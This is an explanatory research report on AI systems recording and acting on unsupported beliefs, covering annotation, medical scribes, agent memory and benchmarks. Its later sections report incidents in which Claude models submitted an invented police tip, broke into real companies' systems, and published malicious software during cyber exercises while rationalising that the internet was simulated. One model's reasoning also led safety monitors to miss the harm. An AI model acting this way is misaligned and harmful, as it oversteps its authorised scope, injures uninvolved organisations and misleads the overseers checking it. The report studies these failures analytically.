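R is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the text was chosen for checking. If people check 200 of the 10,000 utterances in group A, p is 0.02 and each error they find represents 50 errors in the group. The model marked 1,450 utterances as containing the belief. Subtracting 450 for the 9 errors leaves 1,000, or 10% of the group. Researchers can check some kinds of text more often than others, as long as every text has a known chance of selection above zero. On 18 classification tasks, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

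The checks must measure the error separately in each group. If a researcher pooled the samples, found an average error of 9 points and subtracted it from both groups, the false gap would remain. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends measuring errors within subgroups and hiding the outcome from the checkers. It also shows that a random sample reveals little about rare errors. In its data, 250 randomly chosen postings would contain only about 18 of the misses to be measured, spread over ten subgroups.

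A correction also carries over the human checkers' standard, including their mistakes. If the people checking a search dialogue don't record routine goals such as following directions, the correction will remove those goals from the estimate even where the dialogue supports them. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need perfect labels but does need at least three imperfect annotators, who can be people or models. This seems risky for unsupported beliefs if the models share a tendency, such as reading too much into "yes", because their agreement could be mistaken for evidence.

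### Labels as training data

Developers can also use the labels to train another model, and then a few points of error matter more than they seem to. In the example, the annotator labels 91% of utterances correctly, but about 47% of the utterances it marks as containing the belief don't contain it. A new model trained to recognise the belief would get almost as many wrong examples of it as right ones.

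If those errors were scattered at random, the new model might average many of them out. If they followed a pattern, such as a belief after every "yes", it could learn the pattern as if it were part of the task. Testing the new model on labels from the same annotator wouldn't reveal the problem, since copying the errors would raise its score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports a related effect, in which evaluating models against labels that people had made with a model's suggestions significantly raised the models' reported performance.

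### Records that people consult later

Statistical correction fixes an average but leaves every wrong entry in place, so it doesn't help someone who looks up a single record, as doctors do with clinical notes. AI scribes draft these notes from recorded consultations, which is much the same job as annotating dialogue.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. One model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, two models tried to refute each important candidate, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Additions made up 29% of the surviving errors and omissions 23%.

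In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. The recording doesn't rule out an allergy, so the entry is unsupported rather than false, but it could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Another note gave a patient's name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, because the real name was inaudible. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultations were by telephone.

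The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues rechecked a sample with more lenient instructions, the share of candidates that counted as errors rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The scribes also had no patient records, which might have supplied names and dates, and excluding those two kinds of error lowers the rate to 24.8%. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But both also accepted every rejected candidate mixed into their samples, so either the strict count is too low or clinicians readily accept whatever someone flags.

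Evidence from real clinics is less alarming but supports the same conclusion. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 pilot in which physicians checked 356 draft notes from their own appointments. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts, and in 2.5% they rated the hallucination as a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in outpatient clinics, where 47% of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen hallucinations, including drug allergies and medications that nobody had discussed.

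Doctors are supposed to correct these drafts before signing them. In the pilot that Taylor and colleagues studied, physicians left 14.9% of the notes with editing data unchanged. Many of those notes may have been fine, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. In Ontario, the Auditor General's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators noticed inaccuracies in notes from most of the scribe vendors the province approved. A consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. According to CP24 (2026), the software didn't have to make users confirm they had checked a note, and the responsible minister replied that doctors make the final decisions about treatment.

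A doctor can correct an invented entry only after noticing it. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later received a medical letter recording drug use that had never happened, an error she found herself.

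## What changes when a recorded belief guides an action

A doctor usually reads a medical record before treating the patient and may notice a wrong entry. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz are concerned with cases where the model itself acts on the entry. The first version of their paper warned of harm to team performance and safety. The revised version describes unsupported beliefs as "not directly harmful in isolation" but able to mislead later reasoning if someone acts on them.

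Neither version tests the claim about agency. The models in the study annotated conversations that had ended years earlier, and nothing they wrote could reach the searcher. The claim is a reasonable conjecture, but it leaves open how often an unsupported belief would cause harm, and under what conditions.

The revised paper also ranks unsupported beliefs as less severe than false ones. That makes sense for an annotator, because nobody has shown the unsupported entry to be wrong. The distinction matters much less for an agent. If an agent acts on a wrong belief about whether a door is locked, the result is the same whether or not a transcript could have corrected it. In their follow-up on video-game teams, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz note that nobody can tell false beliefs from correct ones without a ground truth. An agent usually has no ground truth when it has to act.

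### From the record to the action

Suppose a model does the director's job in the search task. It tells the searcher, who is in room 3, to go through the door on the left into room 2. The searcher answers "okay", meaning "I heard you", and stays put for a moment. The error can then spread in six steps:

1. **Record.** The model writes "the searcher is in room 2". The transcript neither confirms nor contradicts this.
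2. **Plan.** The next blue box is in room 4. On the map, the way there from room 2 is through the right-hand door.
3. **Precondition.** The plan works only if the searcher is in room 2. The system looks this up in its own record, finds "room 2" and continues.
4. **Action.** The model tells the searcher to take the right-hand door.
5. **Changed world.** From room 3, that door leads to the hallway. The searcher goes through it and says "okay, I'm through".
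6. **Memory.** The model records that the searcher is in room 4. When the searcher reports seeing no blue box, it also records that room 4 doesn't have one.

The third step compares the record with itself, so it is not the safeguard it appears to be. The last entry is harder to spot than the first because the searcher did look and found no box. Someone who later checked it against the transcript would find a sentence that seems to support it.

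Agents that work over many sessions often store such entries in a separate memory and read them later without the original conversation. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several memory systems on long simulated conversations. In some conversations, the assistant mentioned a false detail about the user, and the user didn't respond to it. On the shorter of two datasets, the systems stored between 19% and 55% of these details, as if the user had agreed. Most systems also missed over half of the updates they should have made, so old entries stayed in memory after the facts had changed. Newer systems may do better.

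Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 memories that models had written. Between 17% and 21% lacked support even after a search of the earlier conversation. Some memories combined true facts into a claim the conversation never established, for example by recording a plan as already carried out. The entry "the searcher is in room 2" is the same kind of error, because the director had only asked the searcher to go there.

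### Where people stop looking

Someone reviewing an annotation file can read "the searcher is in room 2" next to the transcript and check where the claim came from. When a model acts, its supervisor may see only the instruction it gives, such as "Take the right-hand door." That instruction looks harmless, but the supervisor can't judge it without knowing where the searcher is and where the model thinks they are. Approving an action is therefore a weak check on the belief behind it unless the system also displays that belief.

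People also approve fewer individual actions as they get used to an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The study also covers other agents that use Anthropic's models. For these, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex.

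Anthropic doesn't interpret this as neglect, because experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is what an agent with a wrong belief needs. But people interrupt when they notice a problem, and they may not notice one in an instruction based on a plausible guess until it fails.

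### A simple cost model

The expected loss from acting on unsupported beliefs can be written as:

```
expected loss = n × u × q × m × L
```

- n is the number of decisions.
- u is the chance that a decision rests on an unsupported belief.
- q is the chance that such a belief is false.
- m is the chance that nobody, including the agent, catches the error in time.
- L is the average loss from an uncaught error.

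Take u = 0.2, q = 0.3 and m = 0.5, which are purely illustrative values. Each decision then has a 3% chance of an uncaught error. Over 100 decisions, the agent makes 3 such errors on average, and if the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. (People without video also recorded 0.20 unsupported beliefs per utterance in the search task, but that is a coincidence. It's a rate of entries, whereas u concerns decisions.)

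An annotator that gains control of a tool may invent beliefs at the same rate as before, but more decisions follow from its entries, fewer people look at them first, and the losses may be larger. In the formula, an unused annotation file has n = 0 and causes no loss. Once a researcher publishes a finding from it, however, the file has informed a decision, so annotation isn't harmless in itself.

The value of q is especially uncertain. Most of the unsupported or distorted content from the best news summariser that Maynez and colleagues studied was wrong. By contrast, almost all the facts that GPT-5.6 Luna filled in for people with famous names were true of the celebrity. An agent acting on Luna's labels would nearly always be right if the texts were about the celebrities, but often wrong if they were about other people with the same names.

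### Many unsupported beliefs never affect a choice

Most entries in a mental model trace probably wouldn't change what an agent does. For example, a model that records that the searcher's goal is to follow the director's directions will give the same next instruction as it would have without that entry. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the unsupported beliefs in the search task could have changed an instruction, so u could be far below 0.2.

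Even if only a small share of unsupported beliefs changed a model's instructions, that could matter when the model records so many. Claude Sonnet 4 had 1,510 unsupported beliefs by its own count. If one in fifty had changed an instruction, that would be about 30 instructions across six short conversations, or five per conversation.

It's also hard to know in advance which beliefs are irrelevant. The pink boxes in the search task became relevant only when the experimenter interrupted after five minutes. An invented pink box recorded in the second minute would have had no effect until then, but it could have led the searcher to the wrong room with three minutes left.

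### Feedback can correct a belief, if the agent uses it

An annotator of an old transcript gets no feedback on its errors, but an agent often does. If the model mentions a right-hand door that isn't there, the searcher will probably object, and the model can correct its record. It can also ask which room the searcher is in. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In this respect, agency makes unsupported beliefs less dangerous, because an agent can get evidence that the transcript lacks.

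Errors can also shrink as agents pass information to one another. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which follows individual claims through chains of models, therefore measures recovery as well as amplification.

But feedback works only if the wrong belief leads to an observation that conflicts with it. In the six-step example, room 3 also had a right-hand door, so the searcher had no reason to object. Some beliefs also prevent the test that would refute them. For example, a searcher who hears that a door is locked may never try the handle.

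An agent can also receive the right evidence and ignore it. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do household tasks in a text-only simulation. In one example, the agent sees a knife on a table and then reasons that it still needs to find one. The researchers collected 100 such cases and asked the agents about the relevant fact before an action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. The agents started out undecided and formed a strong wrong belief once they had acted. Seeing the result weakened that belief only slightly. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the history, the agents succeeded much more often.

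These cases show that an agent can keep a wrong belief despite contrary evidence, but not how often this happens, because the researchers selected cases in which the agent had overlooked something. The agents in this experiment had also received further training on the household tasks, so large general-purpose models may behave differently. Still, m should include the chance that the agent receives feedback but fails to use it.

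### Errors that depend on one another

The 95% figure assumes independent decisions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the same arithmetic for long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, all t steps succeed with probability p^t. At p = 0.97, the chance that every step has succeeded drops below one half at the 23rd step. The paper presents this as a simplification, and real agents can differ from it in two ways.

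Several decisions may share a premise. If every ten decisions rest on the same belief about the searcher's location, they are right or wrong together. The average number of errors stays the same, but their distribution changes:

| Decisions per shared belief | Average errors in 100 decisions | Chance of at least one error | Average errors when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 3 |
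| 10 | 3 | 26% | 11 |
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 100 |

Shared beliefs make failures rarer but larger, so testing is more likely to miss them. Someone who tested the agent in the last row ten times would have a 74% chance of seeing no failure.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. An agent that publishes software remembers that a library passed verification, which depended on a valid signing key. Later the user mentions that the key has been revoked, without naming the library. Agents that remembered only separate facts published 62% of the items that had become invalid because of a failure elsewhere. In some of the simulated worlds, more than ten items depended on a single key or similar component. No record was false when the agent stored it, so checking it then would have found no error.

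An error can also make later errors more likely, which raises the average number of errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found this effect in models that answered without reasoning first. Suppose the first uncaught error doubles the risk of error in every later decision from 3% to 6%. The chance of at least one error in 100 decisions stays at 95%, but the average number of errors rises from 3 to about 5.

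Inherited errors are common in long data-analysis tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted the failures of several models and found that between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) came from losing track of the state of the analysis over many turns. In the largest group of these, the model's own step was correct but built on an earlier wrong result. Forgetting earlier information was less common. The figures cover analysis failures in general, so they don't show how many began with an unsupported belief.

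### Losses that cannot be undone

One hundred small losses and one large loss affect an average equally if they add up to the same amount. Using the average is reasonable when the searcher can walk back from the wrong room. If a single error can end the task or injure someone, the chance of any error matters more than the average.

With the illustrative values, 6% of decisions rest on a false unsupported belief. To have a 95% chance of making 100 decisions without an uncaught error, m would have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.009, which means the agent and the people around it would have to catch more than 99% of these errors instead of half.

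Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Claude made these classifications and could not see what happened outside the data. If irreversible actions are as error-prone as others, the illustrative agent has about a 2.4% chance of making at least one irreversible error in 100 decisions. That risk may be acceptable for a single run, but a company that repeated the 100-decision run a thousand times should expect about 24 such errors.

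### Omissions can be worse

The cost model counts only beliefs that a language model adds, but omitting one can do more damage. In their follow-up, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz imagine a specialist who knows that a chemical spill requires special gear and a team leader who doesn't. They argue that omissions do the most harm when the consequences are irreversible, and that false beliefs are most dangerous during ongoing action. They don't name a situation in which unsupported beliefs are the main danger.

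Medicine provides some evidence on omitted actions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested language models and clinical AI tools on cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. Following a system's recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the systems.

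An agent that avoids every uncertain action is therefore not necessarily safe. But omitting an action is different from omitting a belief. Although the aspirin allergy that an AI scribe invented was an added belief, acting on it would mean leaving out aspirin. The study by Wu and colleagues would count a recommendation that did this as an omission, so its figures can't show whether missing or invented beliefs cause more harm.

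### How the ranking of annotators depends on the use

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz gave all four types of discrepancy the same weight in the search task. In their follow-up, they argue that weights should depend on the task, including its time pressure and the severity of the consequences, but they don't test any such weights. Their published counts make it possible to try some. The table shows weighted discrepancies per utterance when an unsupported belief counts 0, 1 or 3 times as much as any other discrepancy:

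| Annotator | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.52 | 1.08 | 2.21 |
| Gemma | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.89 |
| People without video | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.65 | 2.97 | 5.62 |

A weight of 0 suits a project that never uses the extra entries, and o3-mini ranks first at that weight. A weight of 3 might suit an agent that acts on whatever it records, and at that weight the people rank first and o3-mini third. The people overtake o3-mini at a weight of about 1.8 and overtake Gemma at about 2.5, while Claude ranks last at every weight.

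If omissions count three times as much instead, Gemma scores best at 1.11, followed by o3-mini at 1.77 and the people at 2.05. This result deserves little trust because Gemma judged its own work and flagged only one omission across all six dialogues.

The judges' errors affect the other comparisons too. In the hand-checked dialogue, the judges' flags were correct much less often for the people than for Gemma or o3-mini. If those rates held for every dialogue and every type of discrepancy, the people would come first whenever an unsupported belief is weighted more than about 0.4 times as heavily as an omission.

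## Experiments and incidents in which agents acted on unsupported beliefs

The weights in that comparison are guesses. Researchers have tested the risk more directly by letting models act in a game and in simulated workplaces, and found that models acted on beliefs they had no evidence for. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models did the same on real systems. These incidents are harder to interpret, because the belief a model states isn't always the reason for its action.

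### A bomb-disposal game

In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) built a text game that resembles the search task. Three agents, all running on the same language model, looked for five bombs in five connected rooms. Each bomb had a code of one to three colours, and the team had to cut wires of those colours in the right order. Each agent had cutters for two of the three colours and saw only the room it was in, but it could message the others. An agent had to inspect a bomb to learn its code.

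Agents sometimes claimed to know a bomb's code without inspecting the bomb. They also searched for bombs their team had already defused and reasoned about bombs that didn't exist. Such errors could spread through messages. In one case, an agent announced it was moving to a room it couldn't reach, which gave its teammates reason to think it would know what was inside.

Li and colleagues suspected that the agents went wrong because they had no explicit record of their beliefs. In a second version of the game, each agent kept a written list of what it believed about the rooms and bombs, and updated it after every observation. These are the results for GPT-4, then a leading model:

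| Measure | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the game's rules allowed | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Rounds needed to defuse all the bombs | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Correct answers about what the agent itself knew | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Correct answers about what a teammate knew | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct answers about what a teammate thought the agent knew | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The share of invalid actions fell from 28.2% to 13.9%, a 50.7% reduction. Li and colleagues present this as support for their explanation of hallucination, but the figure covers every kind of invalid action. It includes, for example, trying to use a cutter the agent didn't own, which meant the agent had overlooked something in its instructions. Li and colleagues also describe hallucinated actions as "valid but infeasible", which suggests that many were never counted as invalid. Some probably were, since the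 game had an error message for inspecting a bomb in a room without one. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much the list reduced actions based on unsupported beliefs. It also had only three trials per condition.

The list probably helped mainly as a memory. Apart from the rules, agents remembered only the previous two rounds, so an agent without a list could forget a code it had seen. Current models could keep the whole game in context and might gain less from a list. But the list also let an agent enter a code as "unknown" and change it to "red" after inspecting the bomb, a feature that the search-task record lacks.

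In this game, the errors mostly slowed the teams down. GPT-4 teams defused every bomb in every trial, with or without the list. Without the list, they took almost all of the 30 rounds allowed, while a planning program with complete information took six.

### Frozen decision points

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for similar errors in simulated offices, websites, code repositories and computer desktops. They call an action hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its past actions and their results, or its current observations. For example, an agent hallucinates if it clicks a button that isn't on the page, but not if it opens the wrong menu because it doesn't know the software.

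In one test, an agent asks a colleague called Huang Jie for the list of participants in a meeting. Huang Jie asks which department organised it, and nothing the agent has seen contains the answer. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the Engineering department and asked for the list again, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user for the missing information. DeepSeek-chat's reply scored zero, and under the scoring rules it would have scored zero even if Engineering had organised the meeting. This rule conflicts with the paper's description of hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. The rule is better than the description because the agent had no way of knowing the answer and someone else was about to rely on it.

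Other tests involve beliefs that the evidence contradicts. In one, an agent has to send two people separate messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tries to open Mark's chat, but the click fails. The page still shows Mike's chat, but the agent assumes Mark's is open and sends Mark's password to Mike. In this report's terms, that assumption is a false belief. The benchmark counts false and unsupported beliefs together, so its overall rates don't measure unsupported beliefs alone.

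To build the tests, Zhang and colleagues edited tasks from existing benchmarks to make errors more likely and ran agents on them. They picked out steps where agents tended to hallucinate even though they had enough information for a sound decision. They saved everything the agent had seen up to that step and used OpenAI's o4-mini to write variations. Each model then gave only the next action, which o4-mini classified as faithful, hallucinated or incomplete, meaning that the agent kept exploring without resolving the issue.

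The table shows the percentage of hallucinated actions for five of the 13 models:

| Situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-reasoner | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks a question the agent can't answer | 37.1 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| An action didn't have the expected effect | 20.5 | 26.9 | 38.5 | 36.5 | 56.4 |
| The goal is impossible | 45.7 | 41.2 | 59.3 | 34.8 | 55.7 |
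| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 20.3 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 5.3 | 43.5 |
| The history contains repeated actions | 32.5 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 21.3 | 59.1 |
| The history contains failed actions | 18.5 | 32.5 | 31.1 | 7.0 | 37.1 |
| A pop-up appears | 15.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| All tests | 29.0 | 30.8 | 33.9 | 25.7 | 44.2 |

The first row is closest to the problem in annotation, because the agent lacks a fact and can either invent it or admit that it is missing. All 13 models invented something in at least a quarter of these tests. The reasoning model DeepSeek-reasoner invented something more often than DeepSeek-chat (42.8% against 26.6%), which resembles Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training made two models less willing to abstain. However, DeepSeek-reasoner did much better than DeepSeek-chat when the goal was impossible (34.8% against 60.0%). Neither DeepSeek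 model could process the longest tests, so their figures aren't fully comparable with those of the other models.

Small differences between models mean little here, because o4-mini agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample of 160 actions. It recognised about 79% of the actions that people had labelled as hallucinated.

The rates are also much higher than they would be across all of an agent's decisions, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult moments. Nobody knows how many of an agent's decisions resemble these tests, but if one in 50 did, a 30% error rate in the tests would mean errors in 0.6% of all decisions. Each test stops after one action, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake at the next step. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

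Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for open-ended conversation teaches models to fill gaps with something plausible. This explanation fits the earlier evidence on guessing, but they didn't test it. They also describe the behaviour as rare in human decisions, but they didn't give their test to people, and people in the search task also recorded unsupported beliefs.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

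On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The company disclosed the incident on 9 October, along with several others. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) has a category for cases like this, in which Claude submits a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't.

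The model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

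In the form, the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the fields for a name and contact details empty.

The tip was flagged as spam, for reasons the police haven't explained, and never reached the investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and, according to the police, notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a statement in which the police reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

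The tip combines several kinds of error. The page neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that someone was near that street, so that claim is unsupported. The claim to remember seeing that person is false because the model wasn't there, and "the description" refers to nothing.

The model probably didn't believe any of this. Anthropic, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but adds that its view may change. The assigned task fits this explanation. The blank contact fields are weaker evidence for it, because people who send anonymous tips also leave them blank. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction that prevents it from finishing a task. That doesn't seem to apply to the tip, because nothing was preventing the model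 from finishing its task.

If the model was writing sample text, its more important mistake was about the form. It may have assumed that submitting the text was harmless, or it may never have considered who would read it, and the tip alone isn't enough to tell which.

This makes the incident an imperfect example of the danger Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe. The model probably didn't rely on the tip, but a detective might have. Harmless sample text becomes a false witness statement once someone can act on it, whatever the model "believed" when writing it.

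We can't calculate the rate of such errors from this case without knowing how many forms the model encountered and how many it submitted with invented content. Fortune mentions another case in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Because the tip went undetected for 72 days, a count of known cases could easily be too low.

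### Real systems treated as part of an exercise

Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities with exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from an invented organisation. In some runs, models broke into the systems of real organisations instead. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents across six runs.

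The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. If a model believed that everything it could reach was simulated, its belief was false but supported by its instructions.

The evidence changed as the runs went on, and each model responded differently:

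- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't reach its invented target but found a real company with the same name. In four runs, it broke into that company's systems and got access to several hundred rows of data. It realised each time that the company was real, but continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
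- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It later worked out that they had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

At the beginning of these runs, Mythos 5's false belief that it was in a simulation was supported. Once it had strong evidence that the internet was real, the belief was no longer supported, and the model had the means to know it was false.

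Opus 4.7 instead accepted that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. The instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise, so nothing in them supported or ruled out this assumption. Of all these cases, this case comes closest to an unsupported belief that led to real harm. A person who found a real company instead of an invented one would probably have asked before going further.

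### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test setup, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had false information, and the company thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. But it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped, but cautioned that three incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

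By 31 August, Anthropic placed more of the blame on the models' reasoning than it had earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It had concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also regretted its "strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had based them only on Claude's own statements.

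The facts of the first three incidents hardly changed between July and September, but Anthropic revised its explanation after studying the models' written reasoning more closely, examining their internal activity and rerunning parts of the incidents. In the reruns, the researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing the evidence it had seen, and checked whether it acted differently. If a belief causes an action, evidence that changes the belief should also change the action.

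| Model | Stated belief | Evidence for it | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The real company was part of the exercise | Neither confirmed nor contradicted | It attacked significantly less often after hints that it had no authorisation |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Supported at first, then contradicted | It behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous |
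| Internal research model | It was using a copy of the whole internet | Supported at first, then contradicted | It continued the attack in most reruns |

Opus 4.7's assumption about the target does seem to have influenced its behaviour, since hints that it was wrong made the model more cautious. The model almost never questioned the assumption on its own. This supports Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's argument and suggests that clearly stating which systems were off limits could have prevented much of the harm.

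The evidence for Mythos 5 points the other way. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions. In the original run, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was a simulation. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

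The belief may still have made a difference, because Mythos 5 did stop when the evidence left no doubt. It may have needed very little evidence to continue and near certainty to stop, which would fit all of these results. Correcting an unsupported belief wouldn't be enough to make such an agent safe, because it would act the same way if it were unsure.

The internal research model continued in most reruns, so Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped in the original run by luck. This weakens the encouraging part of the July account.

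In a separate incident, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. This kind of behaviour therefore doesn't require a misconfigured environment, which also suggests that the false instructions were less important.

A model's stated belief can also mislead whoever is supposed to check it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. The monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning convinced them that nothing was real.

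### Why the counts don't give a rate

Six runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which models act on unsupported beliefs. The review covered runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, while a break-in required Claude to reach it and find a real target. In exercises that worked as intended, the belief that everything was simulated was true, and acting on it did no harm.

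The first review was also incomplete. In August, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This suggests that break-ins like these are very rare in Anthropic's records, but the scan wasn't designed to count unsupported beliefs that caused less damage.

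The incidents weren't independent. All four occurred in exercises from the same partner, and four of the seven runs attacked the same company. Because such runs share a premise, the next misconfiguration could cause no incidents or several.

### Newer models in a simulated version

To test newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also did worse than the other models on related tests. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced the problem.

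Like the rates in MIRAGE-Bench, these figures come from a situation designed to provoke the error, so they don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary use. They are also hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test can't distinguish a model that has recognised a simulation from one that would make the same statement on the real internet.

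## Checking a stated belief against its source

Annotations are easier to check than the written reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitors, because a person or program can compare each entry with the source. Current methods find most unsupported claims but also flag many supported ones, and some miss errors that a model makes consistently.

In the search dialogue, the searcher says, "No, it's blue, and the door behind it is shut." Suppose an annotator records that the searcher believes the box is blue and the door behind it is locked. The searcher's statement supports the belief about the box's color but not the belief that the door is locked.

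### Splitting an entry into single claims

One approach breaks an entry into single claims and tests whether the source entails each one. The input is the transcript and the annotation, and the output is a verdict on every claim:

1. Split the entry into "the searcher believes the box is blue" and "the searcher believes the door behind it is locked".
2. Find the utterances that bear on each claim, in this case the searcher's reply.
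3. Ask a model how likely it is that the reply supports the claim.
4. Flag every claim that falls below a chosen threshold.

The first claim should pass and the second should fail, unless the checking model treats "shut" and "locked" as the same thing. Without the split, the checker would have to give one verdict on an entry that is half right. FActScore, an early method of this kind, checked biographies written by ChatGPT and found support for 58% of the facts, according to *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

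Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied such a checker to answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported passages in model-written text. Their system split the answers into claims by fixed rules, which sometimes left two facts in one claim. For example, one claim was that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the date, so deleting the claim also removed the supported prison term.

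A model with 32 billion parameters then judged each claim against the source. These are the results for the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to the human markings:

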